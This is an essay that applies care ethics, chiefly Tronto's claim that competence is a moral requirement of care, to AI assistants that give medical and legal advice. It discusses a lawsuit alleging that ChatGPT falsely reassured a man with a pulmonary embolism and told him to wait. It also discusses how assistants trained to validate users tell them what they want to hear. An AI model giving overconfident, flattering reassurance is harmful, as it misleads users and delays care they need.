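# Competence as a moral requirement of care, and the reliability of AI assistants

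## Care ethics and the ways AI assistants go wrong

Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from people's needs and their dependence on one another, and ask how best to meet those needs. In the American political theorist Joan Tronto's version, competence is one of the moral requirements of giving care, so a carer must be able to do the work well enough to meet the need. Care that leaves the need unmet, or makes it worse, is a failure, however kind the carer's intentions. Philosophers developed these ideas with parents, nurses and teachers in mind. The ideas are now also relevant to AI assistants, systems such as ChatGPT that answer questions or do tasks for people in ordinary language, because hundreds of millions of people ask them about their health.

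In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to his complaint, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) summarises, he had asked ChatGPT about dizziness and swings in his blood pressure. The replies called these "not something dangerous" and "very likely another minor piece of the long story." They advised him to stay in his recliner and put the threshold for serious concern at eight to ten more episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, the reply was that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." Hours later he collapsed with a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He had put off treatment for about six weeks. He survived, but says the collapse cost him his job, his ministry and eventually his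 home.

This is one side's account. The pastor's lawyers call the conversations manipulative and coercive in *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

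If the account is accurate, an engineer might call the failure a defect, meaning a wrong output from a model that usually does better. The claims in the lawsuit include strict liability, negligence and practising medicine without a licence. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product whether or not anyone was careless, while negligence requires that someone fell short of a standard of conduct. Morality has a similar distinction. A daughter who gives her father the wrong tablets because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has not met his need, but she is not to blame. Whether care failed is therefore a separate question from whether some person or organisation is to blame for the failure.

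### From Gilligan to Tronto

Care ethics grew out of psychology and took shape as a distinct theory in the 1980s. Lawrence Kohlberg had measured moral development by how far a person's reasoning moved towards universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys on his scale. His student Carol Gilligan thought the scale was at fault. Her best-known evidence, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), comes from two children who considered whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his wife. Jake reasons almost arithmetically that life outranks property, so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy worries that Heinz will go to prison and leave his wife in new trouble, and she expects the druggist to help once someone explains the situation to him. Amy looks less mature on Kohlberg's scale, but Gilligan argued that she was addressing a different problem, how to mend relationships on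 which several people depend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* notes that Gilligan described the difference as one of theme rather than gender, though she never fully gave up the association with women.

Two years later the philosopher Nel Noddings published *Caring*, which analyses the relation between a "one-caring" and a "cared-for." Its central notion is engrossment, in which the carer takes in the other person on that person's own terms, resists projecting herself onto them, and sets her own motives aside. Noddings places much of the moral weight on the carer's inner state, and later writers disagreed about how much it should carry. Michael Slote equates care with a motivational attitude of empathy. Virginia Held and Eva Feder Kittay prefer to call care a practice, partly because talk of virtues and feelings makes it easy to forget that care is work. Treating care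 as a motive implies that a kind but mistaken adviser cared but was unlucky or ignorant, while treating it as a practice implies that the adviser attempted care and failed.

Tronto is among those who describe care as a practice. In 1990 she and Berenice Fisher proposed defining care as a "species activity" that includes everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair our world" and so make the best life they can there. By "world" they mean people's bodies and selves as well as their surroundings. Tronto (2016) repeats the definition in *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*. She admits that its breadth leaves people a little stunned, since it covers brain surgery, doing the laundry and detailing a car.

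Critics complain that Fisher and Tronto's definition of care covers almost everything. Diemut Bubeck's narrower definition requires face-to-face interaction and a need that the person could not possibly meet alone. She calls meeting the needs of people who could look after themselves "service." Under her definition, a chatbot's reply to a medical question is not care, whatever its quality. Helping someone decide whether to go to hospital is clearly care under Fisher and Tronto's definition, but they describe care as a "species activity," meaning something that humans do, which leaves open who the carer is when a machine writes the advice.

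### The four phases of care

Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases, and Tronto ties a moral quality to each. In an invented example, an old man who lives alone comes home from hospital with a wound on his shin. His neighbour sees that his curtains stay closed until noon and works out that he is struggling. Recognising his need is the phase called "caring about", and its quality is attentiveness. This does not yet commit her to anything, since people often notice a need and think only that somebody ought to help. When she tells him that she will come every other morning to change the dressing, she moves on to "taking care of", whose quality is responsibility.

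Changing the dressing is care-giving, which calls for competence. The carer has to wash her hands, choose the right covering and know what an infected wound looks like. If she presses cotton wool straight onto the wound, the fibres will stick to it, and pulling them off will damage the new skin. The last phase is care-receiving, which calls for responsiveness. Tronto writes that "care is not complete until the need is met." At the next visit, the carer looks at the leg and asks whether it hurts. If the bandage was too tight, there is a new need and the process starts again.

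In her 2016 text, Tronto calls the second phase "caring for," but in earlier work she called it "taking care of." The older name is less confusing because Noddings uses "caring-for" to mean hands-on help, which is Tronto's third phase. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with." *The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this phase givers and receivers both help decide what care to provide and how.

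In the example one neighbour does everything, but different people often handle different phases of care. Tronto thinks a good deal goes wrong between one phase and the next. For example, the people who control a hospital's budget may understand the need too narrowly, leaving nurses to cope with too few heart monitors. Tronto also coined the phrase "privileged irresponsibility" for how well-off people buy care, delegate the work and so escape responsibility for its quality.

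An AI assistant spreads the phases of care across more parties. The developer, which trains the model, may never learn of a particular user's need. The deployer, which offers the assistant to users, may be a different company (with ChatGPT, OpenAI is both). The user does most of the noticing. By his own account, Winters also did his share of the fourth phase by coming back to report a new symptom. The assistant encouraged him when it should have reconsidered the advice. If his account is right, the exchange failed in responsiveness as well as competence, and the warmth of the replies made up for neither. Much of the dispute is about whether Tronto is entitled to say that competence "is not simply a technical measure."

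### Wrong answers and overconfident answers

AI assistants can go wrong in several ways. One is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. For example, someone asks for a precedent about tenancy deposits and receives a citation, with two parties, a year and a page number, to a case that does not exist.

An AI assistant can give bad advice without hallucinating. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how researchers at the New York hospital system tested OpenAI's health tool, ChatGPT Health, on written patient scenarios. In an asthma scenario, the tool correctly identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. This error is called under-triage, which means judging a medical case to be less urgent than it is.

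Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and its accuracy. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is stated or implied confidence that exceeds accuracy. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. For example, an assistant abstains when it says, "I can't tell from a description whether this pain comes from your heart."

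In an invented example, assistants A and B answer the same 100 medical questions, and each gets 80 right. A states every answer as certain, so its confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 80%, which makes it overconfident by 20 percentage points. B gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are right, and the other 40 at 65% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right, so it is calibrated at both levels. Both assistants make 20 mistakes, but B signals clear doubt on 14 of its mistakes, while A signals none.

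Suppose now that B abstains on the 40 doubtful questions. Its wrong answers fall from 20 to 6, but users also lose 26 right answers. Abstention is safer only if those users can get help elsewhere, or if a wrong answer would have harmed them more than no answer does. Calibration is also not enough by itself. An assistant that assigned 80% confidence to each of its 100 answers and got 80 right would be perfectly calibrated, but users would not know which answers to check.

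Unwarranted confidence makes a wrong answer worse because it discourages the user from seeking help elsewhere. Someone who reads "probably a strain, but I can't rule out a clot" has a reason to ring a doctor, whereas "not something dangerous" gives them a reason not to.

A single mistake does not establish overconfidence, since B is wrong six times at 90% and is still calibrated. A single reply is overconfident if the available information could not support the confidence it expresses. This seems true of the replies that Winters quotes, because the assistant had only a typed description of dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and no examination. If no medical guidance contains the threshold of eight to ten further episodes, the reply that gave it was also a hallucination.

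### How many people ask

Asking an AI assistant about one's health is now common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, the decision Winters faced. A separate KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year, so the figure of about a third looks reliable.

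Worldwide counts come from OpenAI and cover only ChatGPT. The company says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

The argument that an assistant helps people who have nobody else depends partly on who its users are. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults gave low or no cost as a reason for asking a chatbot, and KFF found that trouble affording or reaching health care also plays a part, particularly for younger adults. But use rises with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 48% of upper-income adults, so the people most likely to use chatbots are not those with the least access to a doctor.

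There is less data on legal use. The best available comes from a British survey that the law reform charity JUSTICE ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026 and described in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. This may overstate chatbot use because the sample came from an online panel. Only 6% of the 233 relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users were less likely than other people to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

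Some of them wanted comfort as well as information, and one told the chatbot they felt "lost and powerless." JUSTICE cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more prone to mistakes, so a frightened person who asks for both comfort and information may get worse advice.

None of these surveys checked whether the advice was good. Users tend to think it is. In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not helpful. These responses matter in Tronto's account because care-receiving is where one finds out whether care worked. But people can report only what they have noticed, and someone an assistant has wrongly reassured may be satisfied with the advice until their illness gets worse.

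### Where the positions part

People who agree on what happened to Winters can still disagree about whether it was a moral failure. Tronto holds that incompetent care is one. An opponent can reply that morality concerns what the helper intended and how hard the helper tried, and that skill is valuable only as a means to good results. Those who side with Tronto then have to say whose failure it is. An assistant may not be capable of failing at care, in which case the failure belongs to the developer, the deployer, or possibly no one. People can also disagree about what to compare the advice with. A flawed answer is a poor substitute for a good doctor, but a person with no doctor to ask may be better off with it than without.

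Other disagreements are empirical. They concern how often assistants are wrong about medicine and law, and whether assistants can identify which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Even if they can, they have to warn users in a way that changes what users do. OpenAI opened its health feature to American users the day after Winters filed his suit, and in its announcement, it warned that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong. People also disagree about whether such a warning fulfills any part of the duty to be competent.

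## The case that incompetent care is a moral failure

Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), gives two arguments for counting competence among the moral qualities of care. They take up barely two pages, and she leaves several steps for the reader to supply. The first argument starts from what care is for. Written out in full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Care is a practice, and its aim is to meet a need.
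2. Incompetent care leaves the need unmet.
3. A practice that does not achieve its aim has failed, whatever the people engaged in it intended.
4. Caring adequately is part of being a morally good person or a morally good society.
5. So incompetent care is a moral failure as well as a technical one.

Tronto uses "practice" to mean thought and action that together serve some end. She calls something "care" only when it involves both the activity and a caring disposition, so the disposition alone is not enough.

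She states the second premise most plainly. People may intend to provide care, and even accept responsibility for it, but if they do it badly then "in the end the need for care is not met." As a claim about every case, this is too strong. The old man's wound may heal even if his neighbour presses cotton wool onto it. Competent people also fail. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, in which two people each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet. One arrives in good time and the dog recovers. The other gets caught in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. The second driver's care failed, though he was neither incompetent nor to blame. The premise is more believable as a claim about what usually happens. Incompetent carers meet needs only by luck, and people who need care should not have to rely on that.

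The third premise also applies to chess, where a player who loses has failed but has done nothing immoral. The moral weight therefore has to come from the fourth premise, and Tronto's wording makes that somewhat difficult. She writes that a morally admirable society must adequately provide care, but that a morally good person need only strive to meet the demands of caring that come up in his or her life. She remarks that "striving" suggests the morality of care does not necessarily depend on success. Someone who strives and fails would then seem to have done everything morally required.

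One way to close the gap is to say that really trying includes finding out whether one can do the job. A neighbour who wants the wound to heal will ask a nurse how to dress it. Tronto hints at this when she asks how competent work could not be necessary "in order to demonstrate that one cares." Incompetence is sometimes evidence that a person doesn't care, but not always. A new father who puts the nappy on back to front hasn't shown whether he loves the baby, but if the neighbour is still using cotton wool after a year, one may doubt how much she cares about the leg.

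The other way is to claim less. The old man had a need, somebody took it on, and it went unmet. That is bad for him, and somebody ought to put it right, even if it doesn't reflect badly on anyone's character. Tronto's argument best supports this weaker conclusion, that the care failed and the failure matters morally, which leaves open whom to blame.

### How far Tronto is a consequentialist

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Tronto says that including competence "obviously" aligns her with this view, but the alignment is partial. She agrees that results count, so if poor care leaves someone with an infected leg, the carer's kind motive does not make up for it.

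Tronto disagrees with consequentialists about which results matter, and she thinks other things matter too. A consequentialist would ask whether the neighbour could do more good by spending her mornings at a food bank that serves fifty people. Tronto mainly asks how people can best meet their caring responsibilities, and this neighbour has told the old man she will come. A consequentialist might also let the neighbour lie to him about the state of his leg if the lie got him to hospital sooner. Tronto says her ethic is not meant to overthrow the rules against lying and breaking promises.

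Meeting a need is also not enough for good care, since competence is only one of the four qualities she asks for. She describes a volunteer who delivers hot meals to people with limited mobility. He could save time by feeding one woman by hand, but the woman may prefer to feed herself. If he feeds her anyway, he deals with her hunger competently but ignores her dignity.

Some care ethicists don't accept even this much of Tronto's view. The philosopher Thomas Randall, for example, lists four values of care in *Values in Good Caring Relations* (2018) and leaves out competence.

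### The argument from bad faith

Tronto's second argument is that if morality does not require competence, people can claim in bad faith to have "taken care of" a problem when they have only accepted responsibility for it and nobody has done the work.

Money makes it easy to arrange care without checking that it is given. Suppose a son pays an agency to look after his mother. He has "taken care of" her in Tronto's sense, but someone else still has to do the work, such as washing her hair, and he may never learn whether anyone did. Tronto calls this privileged irresponsibility. His mother cannot easily complain to him, because he was not the one who came to the house.

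Bad faith is a fault of intention, so a morality of good intentions can condemn a son who suspects the agency is hopeless and avoids asking. It works less well when everyone is sincere. In a large organisation, one person may approve a service, another buy it and a third deliver it, each assuming that someone else has checked that it works. Tronto thinks this is pervasive in large bureaucracies. Nobody in such a case has a guilty intention, but checking whether the mother's hair is clean reveals the failure at once, and we can then ask who was in a position to notice it.

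This argument is about what happens when people hold one another to a lower standard, and it does not depend on the first argument. Someone who believed that only intentions have moral worth could still accept it as a reason to demand competence.

### The teacher who does not know mathematics

Tronto tests her view on a hard case. An underfunded school system orders a teacher to teach mathematics, which he does not know. He does his best. She grants that many moral philosophers would be uncomfortable condemning him, since the fault lies in a lack of resources that he did not cause. She answers that if we absolve him because he was willing to try, "good care becomes impossible." The people who assigned him can say they have taken care of the problem, and nobody makes sure the pupils are learning mathematics.

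This reply conflates the failure toward the pupils with the teacher's blame and the blame of the people who assigned him. The failure toward the pupils is easy to establish, because they needed to learn mathematics and still cannot do fractions, however hard he tried.

Whether the teacher is to blame depends on details that Tronto leaves out. If he tells the head on the first day that he cannot do the job, warns the parents, and works through the textbook one chapter ahead of the class, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask of him except to resign, which might leave the pupils with no teacher. He is more to blame if he bluffs without being told to, for example by confidently teaching that (a + b)² equals a² + b², leaving out the 2ab, and marking down the pupils who get it right. His pupils are then worse off than if they had been given a free period, because they hold a false belief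 and have no reason to check it. Tronto also mentions that he might merely keep the class under control for the hour, which would harm the pupils less than bluffing but suit the administrators just as well.

Tronto's real target is the administrators who assigned the teacher to mathematics. They knew that he knew no mathematics, or could easily have found out, and they can now point to the timetable and report that the subject is covered. A head who advertised for a year, had no applicants and told the parents plainly that nobody was teaching their children mathematics is much less to blame than one who gave the class to an unqualified teacher and forgot about it. Some of the blame may belong to whoever set the budget.

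Tronto's step from the teacher to the administrators does not quite work, though, because excusing him does not excuse them. Blaming him may even help them by giving them someone else to blame. Her example does show that we cannot judge whether anyone met the pupils' need by how hard the teacher tried. We can excuse him completely and still say that the school failed the pupils. The developer of an AI assistant may be in the same position as the school's administrators, though that depends on whether an assistant can be in the teacher's position.

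### When resources are short

Tronto allows one exception, for care that is inadequate because the resources for it are inadequate. She insists on competent work only "short of such resource problems." This is plainly right in simple cases. A paramedic with one ventilator for two patients who need one may lose a patient through no lack of skill.

The exception could cover too many people. Earlier in the same book, Tronto lists material goods, time and skills as the resources that good care depends on. If skills are a resource, a carer who lacks skill is short of resources, and the exception covers exactly the people the rule was meant for. It would cover the teacher in her own example, who lacks a skill and works in a school system that she describes as underfunded. She also says that resources will generally be scarcer than carers would like, so on this reading the rule would apply to hardly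 anybody.

She could keep the rule by removing skills from the list, but that would be unfair to many carers. Skills take time and money to acquire, and often an employer decides whether to pay. A care worker may lack a hoist because her employer won't pay for one, and she may not have been taught to lift a patient safely for the same reason.

A better repair is to treat the exception as a point about blame. Tronto's sentence allows this, because she says that scarce resources make care inadequate, not that they make inadequate care acceptable. The pupils' need goes unmet whatever the reason. A shortage changes who has to answer for that, from the person doing the work to the people who control the money, the time and the training. Read this way, the exception cannot undermine the rule, because it affects who is to blame and not whether care failed.

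Even as an excuse from blame, a lack of resources has limits. A carer still has to use the resources she has competently. A nurse with one heart monitor and three patients cannot monitor all three, but she can connect the patient most at risk and tell the doctor about the other two. An organisation also cannot excuse itself by citing a shortage it chose, such as when a company doesn't test a product because it spent the money on advertising.

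### Keeping to a professional code

Tronto also argues that professional ethics should teach people more than that it is wrong to lie, cheat and steal, and that professionals should not escape responsibility for incompetence by claiming that they kept to their code. A solicitor might guard her client's secrets, bill him honestly and declare every conflict of interest, but still lose his case by missing the deadline for filing his claim.

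Some professional codes explicitly require competence, as the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers do. But Tronto's complaint is about professionals who treat ethics as a list of things to avoid, and it applies whatever their code contains.

In later writing Tronto is more definite about the standard for some kinds of work. She says physicians and engineers have to meet a standard of care that accords with the best scientific evidence. The standard applies to what they do, so they can meet it and still fail. A doctor who prescribes what the evidence supports may still lose the patient, just as the driver in traffic lost the dog. She is not to blame, because she acted competently. Good intentions would not have cleared her if she had prescribed the wrong drug because she didn't know something she could have learned.

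### When good people think badly

The mathematics teacher lacks a technical skill, and an opponent of Tronto can say that his ignorance of algebra is no more a moral matter than an inability to swim. On this view, only what he does about his ignorance is a moral matter. The philosopher Adam Morton describes a kind of incompetence that is harder to dismiss as merely technical. In *Moral Incompetence* (2006), he argues that kind, brave and responsible people can have a persistent tendency to make the wrong choices in certain moral problems. He distinguishes this tendency from bad luck and from practical failings such as a poor memory.

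In one of Morton's examples, a professor named Ruth chairs a graduate student's oral exam. The committee passes the student, Sam, with some hesitation, and agrees that he is not well suited to research. Ruth correctly believes that she ought to tell him this, and to do it kindly. She tells him that he has passed, and then that most of the committee think he doesn't have what it takes. When she sees his distress, she assures him that the department will write strong letters if he applies to law school. Then she remembers she has a class to teach and offers him an appointment the following week. Sam had no idea that the faculty thought this. All his plans centre on academic life, and he falls into a dangerous depression. Morton asks us to suppose that such things keep happening to Ruth without her knowing, because she is too confident in her good intentions to pay much attention to the results.

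Ruth has little tact, which is a social skill, but many people with little tact do no great harm because they know it and allow for it. Ruth could have asked colleagues who knew Sam better how he was likely to take the news, or started a long conversation about his future to find out how bad the news would be for him. She considered neither, and her mistake lay in how she thought about the situation, including her own part in it. In an earlier draft of the chapter, Morton describes the fault as a gap in her knowledge of her own capacities. He adds that someone who underrates their ability to tell painful truths well could make the opposite mistake and withhold them out of kindness.

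The neighbour who dresses the old man's leg could go wrong in either way. She may not know that cotton wool sticks to a wound, which is a gap in technical knowledge that a leaflet would fill. Or it may never occur to her to ask whether she knows enough, in which case she will not look for a leaflet.

Morton compares moral competence to riding a unicycle. Some people with good balance and coordination still cannot ride one, because they cannot combine these abilities in the way unicycling requires. Similarly, a person may be good at predicting how others will react and at handling complicated information, yet fail to combine the two when she has an obligation to someone. Morton does not think there is a separate moral faculty that Ruth is missing. His account makes it plausible that moral failures of competence exist. But it is not much use for sorting actual failures into technical and moral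 ones because, as he admits, in most real cases it is almost impossible to tell how far a person's difficulty is specifically moral.

Morton also describes a "meta-virtue" that matters a great deal for anyone who gives advice: knowing when one's ordinary good qualities and judgement have stopped being reliable. The teacher knows that he cannot teach mathematics, so we can ask whether he was honest about it. Ruth sincerely but wrongly believes that she can break bad news gently, and an adviser who is confidently wrong is more like her. Morton sees something close to a paradox in people's tendency to choose morally confident leaders, who are unlikely to know where their competence ends.

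Morton's argument supports Tronto only in part, because he denies that incompetence is a vice. We condemn people for cowardice or cruelty, he says, but if we understood Ruth we would want to take her aside and suggest that she learn more about her limitations. He would rather call what she lacks a quality of intellect than a virtue. Still, he insists that her incompetence is a morally relevant fault, and that she may be more of a menace than someone who is slightly unkind. This lets Tronto criticise how a person cares without condemning the person, which she must do if she is to say that the teacher failed his pupils even though he did his best.

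### Who decides whether care succeeded

In the examples so far, it was easy to tell whether the need was met, but often it is harder, and care ethicists disagree about who should judge. Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks down and her landlord ignores her. She asks an AI assistant whether she can stop paying rent until he fixes it. The assistant warmly and confidently tells her she can. This is wrong, because where she lives a landlord can evict a tenant for the arrears. She is delighted with the answer, cancels her next payment and sleeps properly for the first time in a week.

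Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher who writes about care and disability, holds that an action is not yet care until the person it is meant for takes it up as care. In an interview, *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, she explains that taking it up means endorsing, in some way, what the carer is doing. The endorsement need not always be conscious, since an unconscious patient's body can take up treatment. She wants to stop carers from assuming that they know best. On this view, a volunteer who spoons a meal into a woman who would rather feed herself has not cared for her, even though the woman is no longer hungry.

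Kittay says that there is no care without take-up, but it does not follow that there is always care with take-up, so her remark does not show that the assistant cared for the tenant well. Bennett's account of Kittay suggests otherwise, because he attributes to her and to Noddings what he calls the recognition claim, that one person has cared for another if and only if the other recognises the actions as caring. The remark he quotes from Kittay supports only the "only if" half of that claim.

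Kittay also thinks that an effort must succeed to count as care. She thinks "care" works like what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called achievement verbs. A doctor can treat a patient for months, but she has cured him only if he gets well. In Kittay's example, a person waters a plant from a nearby glass of clear liquid, which turns out to be vinegar. The plant dies, and the person has not cared for it. Kittay adds that people whose efforts nobody takes up may deserve praise for altruism or good-heartedness, but not as carers.

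The tenant got vinegar, so Kittay can deny that it was care. Her reason would not depend on whether the tenant endorsed it. She would probably qualify this, because she thinks that merely sensing another person's wish to care can help someone flourish, even when the help itself fails. If the tenant sensed such a wish, the good night's sleep counts for something.

Take-up works less well as a test when good advice is unwelcome. If the assistant had told the tenant to keep paying and report the landlord to the council, she might have resented it. On Kittay's view, this advice would not be care until she accepted it. A developer who trained an assistant to win users' endorsement would probably get one that tells them what they want to hear.

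The political theorist Daniel Engster, a critic of Kittay, argues in *Does Care Need Completing?* (2026) that endorsement is not a reliable way to tell good care from bad, and that it does not even protect people effectively against paternalistic abuse. He defends an objective standard based on Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care. Roughly, Darwall holds that what is good for a person is whatever someone who cared about her would have reason to want for her sake. Engster adds attentiveness, responsiveness and respect to this.

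His verdict on the tenant's case is the clearest. Nobody who cared about her would want her to lose her home over a boiler. The advice is already bad care on the night she is pleased with it, and the eviction notice does not make it worse. The drawback of an objective standard is that somebody other than the tenant may have to judge what is good for her. That drawback is small in this case, because whether the landlord can evict her is a question of law and her opinion does not affect the answer. It would be larger if she had asked whether to fight the landlord or move out. Someone who made that decision for her would be overstepping, however well he judged, so care would also require the respect that Engster asks for.

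Bennett objects to drawing a single line between care and its absence. He points out that doctors can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient knowing, so the comparison with curing does not support requiring the recipient to recognise anything. He proposes a scale that runs from care through good care to optimal care, which is the best outcome possible in the circumstances. On this scale, the tenant can be said to have received something, a prompt answer that took her trouble seriously, but one that fell far short of good care.

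It is less clear whether she received care at all. Bennett accepts that good intentions are not enough and that the recipient has to benefit in some way. He suggests that even the lowest degree of care requires the carer to have acted as they ought. He defers the question of how to assess the degrees, though he thinks the threshold is easier to find in professional roles such as nursing. For a professional housing adviser, telling a tenant to do something that could get her evicted surely falls below it. Without a definite threshold, anyone who gives harmful advice politely can claim to have provided a low degree of care.

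Tronto's position is harder to determine than any of these. In 1993 she wrote that the recipient's response is the only way to know whether care has met the need, which can sound like Kittay's view. Bennett argues that this is a misreading and quotes a later passage in which she allows other people in the setting to judge the care too. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) also warns that satisfying consumers may not be the same as caring for them adequately. In markets, consumers are assumed to be rational, autonomous and well enough informed to choose, but people who need care may be none of these. She criticises nursing surveys that only the patient may fill in, because relatives often notice things that the patient does not.

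The same article is equally critical of experts. It says one warning sign of a bad institution is that it uses recipients' lack of expertise as a reason to keep them from judging their care. In the tenant's case, this would mean asking her what she needed, presumably a warm flat she could keep living in, and asking a housing lawyer whether the advice would get it for her. She asked for advice because she did not know the law, so her satisfaction with it cannot show whether it would work.

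## The case that competence is only a means

Tronto's critics accept that competence is useful to carers, but they think it is only a means, like a sharp knife. Philosophers with otherwise very different views hold versions of this position, and one of them is himself a care ethicist.

### The competent torturer

Randall accepts that good care requires competence but denies that competence is one of the values of care. His four values are attentiveness, mutual concern, responsiveness and trustworthiness. To count as another value of care, a quality must by itself guide people towards good care and must not be merely part of another value. He argues that competence meets neither condition.

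Randall says that competence does not in itself draw a person towards caring. Knowing where the nerves run helps a nurse relieve pain, but it also helps a torturer cause it. He excludes empathy and sensitivity for the same reason, since either could help a torturer find out what hurts most.

The idea that competence is only a means is much older than care ethics. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant observes that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, because each achieves its aim perfectly. He also remarks that cold-bloodedness makes a villain both more dangerous and more abominable.

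But a torturer could use attentiveness too, by watching a prisoner's face closely to see which threat frightens him most. Randall avoids this result by adapting Tronto's definition, so that attentiveness means recognising a need and also recognising that somebody ought to do something about it. The torturer recognises only the need, which Randall calls sensitivity and leaves off his list.

Tronto can define competence, like attentiveness, as including a caring purpose. Steady hands alone do not give a torturer the ability to do the work of care well. Either quality is useful to a torturer only if it is defined without that purpose. Randall includes the purpose in attentiveness but leaves it out of competence.

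His argument does show that skill is not always good. Tronto can accept this, because a role can morally require an ability that is worthless or harmful in other people. A lifeguard must be able to swim, for example, even though swimming is also useful to smugglers.

### Whether responsiveness already covers it

Randall's second argument is better. He defines responsiveness as both meeting a person's needs and noticing how the person reacts to the help. A carer needs competence to meet those needs, so listing it separately counts the same thing twice.

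Suppose a retired bus driver asks his nephew whether he can get help with his heating bills. The nephew, who is fond of him, says that unfortunately he can't. A week later the nephew asks whether he was any use, and his uncle thanks him. The uncle qualifies for a payment but never finds out, so he doesn't apply and spends the winter in one room.

The nephew did well on the second part of responsiveness, because he asked how his help had been received and got a good answer. He failed only on the first part, because the uncle needed the payment and went without it. Discovering this failure requires comparing the nephew's answer with the benefit rules, which amounts to checking his competence. So responsiveness can reveal a harm that the recipient never notices, but only because Randall has included competence in it. Tronto's own notion of responsiveness is closer to the second part alone. It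 means staying alert to how the recipient responds and to the abuse that vulnerability makes possible.

Randall says that when a carer delivers care badly and it fails, we ought to be "morally suspicious" of the relation, so he too thinks incompetent care is open to moral criticism. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how to classify competence.

Listing competence separately may still matter in practice. People tend to ask about responsiveness after the help has arrived, whereas they can ask about competence beforehand. The uncle could have asked his nephew whether he knew anything about benefits. Randall can fit that question under the first part of responsiveness, which covers the carer's abilities, but people are less likely to forget it if competence has its own place on the list. This is a reason to keep the separate entry, though it does not prove that competence is a separate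 value.

### Kant's good will

Kant's challenge goes deeper than Randall's because it concerns whether results have any bearing on moral worth at all. He begins the first section of the *Groundwork* by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage, wealth and even health can do harm in a person who lacks one. A good will is good "only through its willing." Even if bad luck or a lack of natural gifts kept it from achieving anything, Kant writes, it would still shine like a jewel. He compares its usefulness to the jewel's setting, which makes the jewel easier to handle but adds nothing to its worth.

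The view is attractive because people have unequal talents. Suppose two sisters take turns looking after their mother, who has dementia. Both get up whenever she calls in the night. One has a knack for calming her, while the other tries just as hard and makes her more agitated. Kant would attribute the difference to a "stepmotherly nature" that gave the second sister less talent. It seems unfair to call her the worse person. If competence were part of moral worth, the first sister would get moral credit for a talent she did nothing to earn.

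However, Kant adds in brackets that a good will is "the summoning up of all the means insofar as they are in our control," not a mere wish. If the second sister has never asked the first how she does it, she has not yet summoned all the means.

Later in the book Kant turns this into the principle that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in their control, so far as reason decides what they do. He thinks this follows from what willing is, because to will a result is to think of oneself as bringing it about, and that already includes using the means. His example is dividing a line exactly in half by a reliable method, which requires drawing two arcs from its ends. We have to learn from mathematics that the arcs are necessary, but a person who knows this and won't draw them does not fully will to divide the line.

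The principle applies easily to care. If a host wants her guest with a nut allergy to be safe, and knows that some sauces contain nuts, she has to read the label. If she can't be bothered, her concern is partly a wish. A Kantian can therefore criticise much incompetence without giving any moral weight to results.

However, the criticism applies only to people who know which means are necessary, as the person in the geometry example knows that the arcs are. A host who has never heard that a sauce might contain nuts uses all the means she knows of, and her guest still ends up in hospital. Nor does the criticism apply to Morton's professor, who never suspected that she was bad at breaking bad news.

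Irrationality is also not always immoral. A poisoner who doesn't bother to learn the fatal dose is irrational because he neglects the means to his end, but this doesn't make him a worse person. Neglecting the means is a moral fault only if one has a duty to pursue the end.

### A Kantian duty to care

In *A Kantian Ethic of Care?* (2005), the philosopher Sarah Clark Miller argues for a duty to help people in need. She starts from the fact that everyone sometimes has needs they cannot meet alone. People who resolved never to help others, on condition that they never received help themselves, would therefore be choosing their own ruin. She concludes that people can be indifferent to need but cannot consistently hold that indifference as a moral position.

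Her duty covers what she calls constitutive needs, which must be met for a person to become or remain an agent, meaning someone able to choose and carry out actions. Her examples are education and a healthy environment. The duty concerns action, so a mother facing her child's fourth tantrum of the day must respond to what the child needs but does not have to feel loving. Carers may choose how to help if they respect the other person's dignity and goals, and they need not wreck their own lives to do it.

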